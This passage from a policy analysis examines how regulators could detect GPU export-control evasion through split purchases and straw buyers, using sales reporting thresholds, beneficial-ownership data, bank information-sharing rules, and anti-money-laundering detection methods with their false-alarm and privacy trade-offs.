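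In October, the U.S. Department of Justice announced another indictment, which charges the owner of a California technology company with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). He allegedly placed one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). If each server held eight GPUs, that order included 216, more than twice Rule A's threshold. According to the indictment, his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months.

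### What large orders mean for a threshold

Most of these cases involved large purchases by a company that hid its real customer or purpose. A quantity threshold would have produced reports on several of the most important buyers. But the reports would have named the front company, and the manufacturer in the $2.5 billion case already knew that name. Officials would still have had to investigate what the company was doing with the servers.

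Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company couldn't store or use most of the servers it bought. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, which would need roughly 100 megawatts, including power for the servers and cooling. An official who compared the purchases with the company's power supply could have seen that it had nowhere to run them. Grunewald and Fist likewise suggest that low power use, few maintenance requests or a lack of customers might expose a cloud company that was passing its chips on to others.

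But the cases can't show whether buyers would still place large orders if sellers had to report them. Exporting restricted chips to China without a license is illegal in any quantity, so smugglers can't make it legal by splitting their orders. They risked some attention by buying in bulk, as the Nvidia inspection shows, but often got the chips anyway. A reporting requirement would give them a new reason to keep orders small. Drug traffickers similarly had little reason to keep deposits below $10,000 until banks began to report larger ones.

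A threshold might still make smuggling slower and more expensive. To get 1,776 GPUs in eight months under Rule A, a single buyer would have to use several sellers that didn't pool their records. If the sellers did pool their records, and the purchases were spread over three separate quarters, the smugglers would need six buyers instead of one. This would be inconvenient, but it probably wouldn't stop an operation that handled $160 million worth of GPUs.

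### Finding out who owns a shell company

If six companies each bought just under the limit, officials would want to know whether one person owned them all. The United States began building a database that could have shown this. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them, and FinCEN started collecting the information in early 2024.

In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all US companies and US persons from the ownership-reporting requirement. The exemption covered about 99% of the companies that previously had to report, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). A newly formed shell company in Texas, Florida or Colorado now generally does not have to report its owners to FinCEN, even if it exists only to buy GPUs.

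Investigators also use the database less. FinCEN gave six federal law enforcement agencies access during a trial, but their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and mostly stayed low through March 2026. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the program and the exemption. The exemption came five months after the decline began, so it can't explain the initial drop. Three of the agencies left the trial, and FinCEN largely paused its work on requests from 22 others in December 2025.

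Without the database, investigators can still ask a shell company's bank about its owners, question the company's agent, or obtain court orders for its records, but they usually have to do this one company at a time. If the database were complete and the owner had reported truthfully, they could search for the owner's name and find all six companies at once.

In some of the smuggling cases, ownership information would have led investigators to people involved in the purchases, but not to the customers in China. Hsu owned Hao Global himself, and the Florida indictment says that two of the defendants owned and controlled Janford Realtor. Bank records revealed more about the customers. Hsu and his company received over $50 million in transfers that originated in China, and the Florida defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million.

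The register would also have left out many foreign shell companies, because it covered only those registered to do business in the United States. Even before the exemption, it would not normally have covered a Malaysian company that ordered GPUs from abroad. A GPU reporting rule could require sellers to ask every company for its owners' names, but since 2025 officials have had no general federal register to check US buyers' answers against.

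## Finding split purchases in combined sales records

Officials who can't find out who owns a shell company can still look for signs that several buyers are working together. Six companies that each order just under the limit may have their GPUs delivered to the same warehouse or pay from the same bank account. If they buy from different shops, no single shop can see the pattern, so officials would need to combine the shops' records.

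### From invoices to groups of buyers

Suppose Rule B requires a shop to report anyone who buys more than eight gaming cards from it in a month. In this invented example, three shops make these sales in March, and none has to file a report.

| Buyer on the invoice | Shop | Cards | Delivery address | Paid by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Computing LLC | 1 | 8 | 12 Mill Road, Unit 4 | Alder Computing |
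| Alder Computing | 2 | 8 | 12 Mill Rd #4 | Alder Computing |
| Birch Design | 1 | 8 | 40 Lake Street | Cedar Repair |
| Cedar Repair | 3 | 8 | 12 Mill Road, Unit 4 | Cedar Repair |
| Dogwood Studio | 2 | 8 | 12 Mill Road, Unit 9 | Dogwood Studio |

An analyst first has to collect the invoices from all three shops, with the buyer's name, quantity, delivery address and payer. A missing record can split up a group of linked purchases. For example, without Shop 3's invoice, nothing connects Birch Design to Alder Computing.

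The analyst then decides which names belong to the same buyer. "Alder Computing LLC" and "Alder Computing" are probably one company that has bought 16 cards in total. A taxpayer number would confirm this or rule it out, but shops don't normally ask for one. Software that matches only identical names would count Alder as two buyers, but allowing approximate matches would sometimes merge unrelated companies.

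Next, the analyst links different buyers who have something in common. Cedar Repair uses Alder's address and paid for Birch's cards, so the three companies form a group, even though Alder and Birch share nothing directly. Together they bought 32 cards, four times the limit. Dogwood Studio is in the same building but a different unit, so it may just be a neighbor. If Shop 2 had left out the unit number, the analyst might have added Dogwood to the group by mistake.

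Some of this information is hard to get. A shop knows where it sent the GPUs, but it may know only that the payment went through, so the analyst would have to ask a bank or card company whose account the money came from. Information about who owns a buyer would have to come from the buyer. An organizer can also avoid linking the purchases by giving each straw buyer money in advance and using separate addresses, though someone then has to collect the GPUs from all of those addresses.

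A large freight forwarder receives goods for thousands of unrelated customers, so matching buyers by delivery address could link them all into one group. The analyst could ignore any address that more than 50 buyers use, but then someone splitting a purchase could hide by sending every order through a busy forwarder.

Finally, the analyst ranks the groups for review by the total computing power each has bought. A university whose 40 laboratories order separately would rank near the top, along with any real straw-buyer network, so someone still has to find out which groups have an ordinary explanation.

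### The missing small orders

Reports filed only above the threshold can't support this kind of search. If the company that wants 5,000 gaming cards places 625 orders of eight, none of them would be reported, so even better software would have no record of them to analyze.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold so that shops report anyone who buys more than two cards in a month. All 625 orders would then appear in the records. The company could respond by buying two cards at a time, which would take 2,500 orders and probably many more straw buyers. But shops would also have to report every customer who bought three cards for a workstation, and buyers who stayed at or below two cards a month would still go unreported.

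Sellers could instead keep records of every sale and search them when officials send a name or an address. This would produce few reports about ordinary customers, and a search could cover orders of any size. But officials would need to know whom to search for. If they suspected Cedar Repair, they could find its orders and then ask about its address and the companies it had paid for. They couldn't ask thousands of shops to find unknown buyers who had something in common, because each shop would search only its own records.

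A full register would record every sale, along with each GPU's serial number and the name of each later owner. Officials could search it for groups without first having a suspect. They could also look up a seized chip's serial number to find the original buyer. Grunewald and Fist list serial numbers, the exporter's identity and the identities of the people involved among the details that would lead directly to enforcement. But the register would depend on owners reporting resales, and after any unreported resale it would list the wrong owner for that chip.

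The best choice probably depends on the product. A register of data-center chips would cover relatively few sellers and buyers, and each chip is expensive enough to justify the paperwork. A register of gaming cards would have to record millions of small sales a year, so leaving the records with the shops seems more practical, even though that would mean giving up the search for unknown groups.

### Information sharing between banks

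The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 created two ways to match customers across banks. Section 314(a) lets investigators ask banks nationwide whether they have dealt with a suspect, and section 314(b) lets banks compare information with each other.

In a 314(a) search, a law enforcement agency gives FinCEN a name for banks to check against their records. According to a FinCEN fact sheet (2025), the agency must certify that it has credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing. Every two weeks, FinCEN posts the approved names on a secure website, with addresses and other identifying details. Banks then have two weeks to check for accounts each named person held in the past 12 months, and for transactions outside any account in the past six months. They reply only if they find a match. A match is just a lead, and the agency still needs a subpoena or other legal process to get the bank's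 documents.

In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organizations, according to FinCEN. The requests went to 13,887 financial institutions, which reported 64,259 matches, or about nine per name. Agencies use the system much more than they once did. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) counted 8,469 requests since late 2002, an average of fewer than 400 a year.

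The searches find accounts, but it is less clear how much those accounts help investigations. An earlier FinCEN fact sheet reported that an average request turned up ten new accounts and 47 new transactions, and that 95% of requests contributed to arrests or indictments. These figures came from feedback by the agencies that made the requests. The agencies also needed credible evidence before making a request, so many of the suspects might have been charged without the searches.

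Section 314(b) lets banks share information voluntarily, without a government request. If a bank suspects that a customer is splitting cash between banks, it can ask another bank whether it has dealt with him, and they can add up his deposits. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury published new guidance on what banks can share, with examples such as accounts that have the same or similar identifying details. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* notes that banks can exchange information in real time and can include attempted transactions. Banks must register before sharing, and they still can't tell each other about a SAR unless they are preparing it together. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* adds that the guidance limits how banks can use what they learn.

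More than 7,200 institutions had registered for 314(b) sharing by fiscal year 2025, up from more than 6,100 in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. The number of SARs that mentioned such sharing rose from 48,223 to about 65,480, still only 1.4% of all SARs. The number of institutions that filed them stayed at about 1,690, so most registered institutions mentioned no sharing. Some may have shared information without mentioning it, or decided after talking to another bank that a customer was innocent and so filed no SAR. Nobody appears to have published a count of the split deposits that banks discovered this way.

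GPU sellers could copy either arrangement, but only with a new law, since they are not financial institutions. A version of 314(a) would help an investigator who had found one shell company trace its other purchases. A version of 314(b) would let a seller ask a competitor about a customer it had doubts about. Both depend on someone becoming suspicious first, so neither would be much help against 53 straw buyers who each seemed ordinary.

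### Looking for too many orders below a limit

An analyst with everyone's sales records could also look for bunching. Nershi found it below the published thresholds of cryptocurrency exchanges. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) looked for it at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. The bank used secret thresholds to decide which transactions its staff should examine, so bunching below them might have meant that somebody had leaked the numbers.

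Like Nershi, Jensen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many transactions would fall near the threshold if nobody avoided it, but they also counted the transactions missing just above it. Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 transactions just below the threshold and 800 just above, and the bank has 1,030 and 790. The excess of 30 and the shortfall of 10 add up to 40, which is 0.08% of a set of 50,000 transactions. To check that a result wasn't due to chance, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, and counted the result as evidence of smurfing only if at least 95% of the estimates were above zero.

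The researchers first tested the method on simulated data. In a set of 50,000 transactions, they replaced 249 larger ones with 534 smaller ones below the threshold, and all three versions of the method detected the change. When they replaced only 49 with 106, none did. In a set of 250,000, they replaced 249 with 554, and two of the three versions detected the change.

They then applied it to real transactions from 2019, about 50,000 of one type and 250,000 of another, and found no evidence of smurfing. The bank had stopped using one of the thresholds in 2020 or 2021, so they also checked whether transaction sizes changed afterward, as they should have if customers had been avoiding it. Sizes in the month before the bank dropped the threshold didn't differ significantly from those in the same period a year later. Comparisons over longer periods did show differences, but those periods included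 part of Denmark's COVID-19 lockdown, which the researchers considered the likelier cause.

The bank may still have had smurfs. The method only detects crowding close to the threshold, and a customer who didn't know the threshold might have kept every deposit far below it. Jensen also worked at the bank. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the researchers kept the thresholds and transaction types confidential.

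For GPU sales, the simulations suggest that one hidden buyer would usually place too few orders to detect. The company's 625 orders over a year would average 52 a month. If shops took 250,000 GPU orders a month, those 52 would be less than a tenth of the 554 small transactions that the method only sometimes detected. Officials could tell from bunching that many buyers were avoiding the limit, but not which ones.

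Spar Nord's secret thresholds may be the more useful idea. A shop that reports only large sales has to know what counts as large, and buyers would soon find out too. If shops reported every sale, officials could set the threshold for review and keep it secret, so buyers wouldn't know how small to keep their orders. Jensen and colleagues point out that bank employees have sometimes helped criminals, so someone at an agency could leak the threshold too.

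### Looking for many small flows into one place

Network methods examine connections between buyers rather than the size of their orders. In a typical smurfing pattern, money spreads from one account to many and then comes together in another. Someone who paid 50 straw buyers to buy GPUs and send them all to one warehouse would create a similar pattern.

Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, give each account a score from −1 to 1 for how closely its surroundings match this pattern. In the simpler version, the score is

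(share of possible links between the middle accounts and the far accounts) − (average share of possible links within each of those two sets).

For the organizer, the straw buyers are the middle accounts and the warehouse is the far one. If all 50 buyers send cards to the warehouse and none deal with each other, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If half the buyers use one warehouse and half use another, half the possible links disappear and the score falls to 0.5. With four warehouses, it falls to 0.25. The score also ignores quantities and dates, so an analyst would have to add those separately.

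Deprez and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. They made 66 networks with added smurfing patterns, then used two larger simulations of bank customers, one with 515,080 accounts and the other with about two million. In the smaller simulation, 16 of the 1,000 accounts with the highest scores were laundering money, while a random 1,000 would have included four or five. A neural network that learned from labeled examples and used the amounts of money found 717 in its top 1,000. But officials starting a GPU database would have few known straw buyers to train it on.

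The basic score also ranked accounts slightly worse than random, on average, when the smurfs were accounts that already had other business. An organizer who recruited working repair shops might therefore be harder to find than one who set up new shell companies.

In a simulation by the same researchers, one bank could see on average only 7% of the network around its clients and couldn't reliably detect smurfing. When the 50 largest banks pooled their data, they could see 42% and detected smurfing about as well as with the full network. This supports combining sellers' records, though detection was only modest even with the full network.

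*Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (Tariq, Kaja and Hassani, 2026) tests a method that builds a small network around each account, then looks for networks that are unusual in size, shape or flow of money. The tests used synthetic data and real data from Libra Internet Bank. The real data had 385,100 accounts, including about 600 known cases. The 385 accounts ranked highest included 36% of the known cases, so more than half of those accounts were known cases. The top 3,851 included 79%, but only about one in eight of those accounts was a known case. The known cases were accounts that had set off the bank's own alerts, so even a correct match didn't prove laundering.

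Tariq and colleagues measure the link between two accounts by adding the payment's share of everything the sender paid out to its share of everything the receiver took in. A small account that sends all its money through a huge one still has a strong link to it, because the first share is 100%. In GPU records, this would keep a straw buyer connected to a busy freight forwarder, but it would also connect every honest small business that used only that forwarder.

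The best real-world test of matching between companies is *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which used records from two Chinese companies, the payment service Alipay and E-Commerce Bank. For each of its accounts, one company listed the transfers to the other company that could be traced back to that account. The other company made a similar list of the transfers that eventually reached each of its own accounts. If two lists largely matched, money had probably left one account, split up, crossed between the companies and come back together in an account at the other.

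After cleaning, the data contained about 49 million accounts. Tian and colleagues checked 100 of the groups their method found. In 59 of them, more than half the accounts were illicit. Another 39 contained at least one illicit account, and the other two were clearly not laundering groups. This is much better than the other results, but they couldn't disclose how many groups the method found in total, and the check didn't measure how many it missed. The method also requires money to pass directly between the two companies, whereas the only link between GPU purchases from different shops may be the warehouse where the GPUs end up.

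### Most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when straw buyers are rare. Suppose the combined records cover 1,000,000 buyers, including 500 straw buyers. A test catches 90% of the straw buyers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- true alarms: 500 × 90% = 450
- false alarms: 999,500 × 1% = 9,995
- share that are right: 450 ÷ 10,445 ≈ 4%.

Officials would have to question about 23 buyers to find one straw buyer. If each inquiry took a full day, 46 employees would need a year to get through the whole list.

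Requiring a link to another flagged buyer could remove most of the false alarms. Straw buyers who work for the same organizer often share an address or a source of money, while honest buyers flagged by chance are usually unconnected. The result depends on how often each kind of buyer has a link. Nobody has measured this, so the percentages in the table are only examples.

| Flagged straw buyers with a link | Flagged honest buyers with a link | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
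|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link required | No link required | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 80% | 2% | 360 | 200 | 64% |
| 80% | 20% | 360 | 1,999 | 15% |
| 20% | 2% | 90 | 200 | 31% |

With good links, almost two-thirds of the alarms are correct, but the method misses 90 straw buyers whom the first test caught. If 20% of the flagged honest buyers also have links, perhaps because they use the same freight forwarders or business parks, most of the benefit disappears. If a careful organizer avoids links between his buyers, the method misses 410 of the 500 straw buyers.

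Links also let officials review groups instead of individuals. Suppose the 360 linked straw buyers work for ten organizers and the 200 honest buyers form 50 groups of four. Officials would then have 60 groups to examine. At 96 cards per buyer per year, the organizers' groups would average 3,456 cards each, while no honest group could exceed 384, so ranking groups by total purchases would put the organizers' groups at the top. In practice, some honest groups would have many more than four buyers, like the university with 40 laboratories.

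Linking people also risks guilt by association, which Tariq and colleagues warn against. Dogwood Studio might come under suspicion just because it rents a unit near Alder Computing. A link is enough reason to check a buyer's other records, but not to seize its cards.

False alarms would be much less of a problem for data-center chips, because so few people buy them. If 5,000 buyers included ten straw buyers, the original test would flag nine of them and about 50 others. Only 15% of the alarms would be right, but officials could easily check all 59.

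### Purchases outside the records

A company can also make purchases that the combined records don't cover. If it buys 500 used gaming cards from their owners, shops' records will still name the original buyers. Online listings might help, but they don't show where the seller got the cards. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted AI chips on three Chinese marketplaces in 2024, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable. If a listing had a photo of a serial number, a full register could identify the chip's first buyer, but ordinary sales records couldn't.

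The lack of data on sales abroad would be a bigger obstacle to detecting smuggling. Most of the Chinese sellers who spoke to journalists worked with several distributors and used shell companies overseas. If a Malaysian distributor sold servers to a shell company in Singapore, the sale wouldn't appear in US records. Grunewald and Fist also mention a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If the records had covered sales to India, an analyst would probably have wondered why a drug company needed so many chips.

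The records would also leave out GPUs bought before the rule began. Grunewald and Fist note that some of the A100s in early smuggling cases could have come from stock China built up before the October 2022 restrictions. Lawmakers could require owners to declare the GPUs they already had, but somebody hiding GPUs would have little reason to comply. This gap would shrink as old chips wore out or fell behind newer ones.

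Lawful bulk buyers also make hidden buyers harder to find in the records. Tariq and colleagues removed very active accounts from one synthetic data set, assuming these belonged to legitimate businesses. Officials might remove large cloud companies to shorten the list, but they would then miss any that were secretly buying for someone else.

### Privacy

A combined database would hold information about many people who aren't suspected of anything. If a list of gaming-card buyers leaked, burglars could learn which homes had $2,000 cards in them. Officials might also use the records for other purposes, such as checking whether a small business had declared all its equipment for tax.

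FinCEN's database shows how widely agencies can share such records. In fiscal year 2025, 464 agencies could search it, up from 432 a year earlier. These agencies and the federal agencies that search the data through their own systems ran more than 63.9 million searches in total. GAO found that FinCEN doesn't track what agencies do with the data they download, although the agencies have to keep their own access logs.

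Under a system like 314(a), sellers could keep their own records and officials would see only the matches. But thousands of sellers would learn from each request whom the government was investigating, and one of them might warn the buyer. Officials also couldn't use the system to search for unknown groups, and that search is the main reason to pool records.

Sellers could also compare their customers without exchanging lists. Tian and colleagues had each institution turn its lists of transfers into short numerical fingerprints and compare only those. The method took a few minutes on simulated data with millions of transactions. Shops could compare delivery addresses in a similar way to find out whether they had shipped to the same warehouse. But the method works only if both sides record the same thing identically. "12 Mill Road, Unit 4" and "12 Mill Rd #4" would normally produce unrelated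 fingerprints, so the shops would have to agree on a standard format first. Anyone who obtained the fingerprints could also check whether a guessed address matched one of them.

Tariq and colleagues consider methods that calculate on encrypted data too immature for banks to use on a large scale. Fingerprints are simpler, but Tian and colleagues tested them with only two institutions, and GPU buyers can choose from thousands of shops.

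Lawmakers could avoid much of the privacy problem by pooling only sales of data-center chips, whose buyers are nearly all companies. They could also delete old records and punish officials who searched without a reason. But if the database left out gaming cards, the company could buy all 5,000 of its cards without appearing in it.
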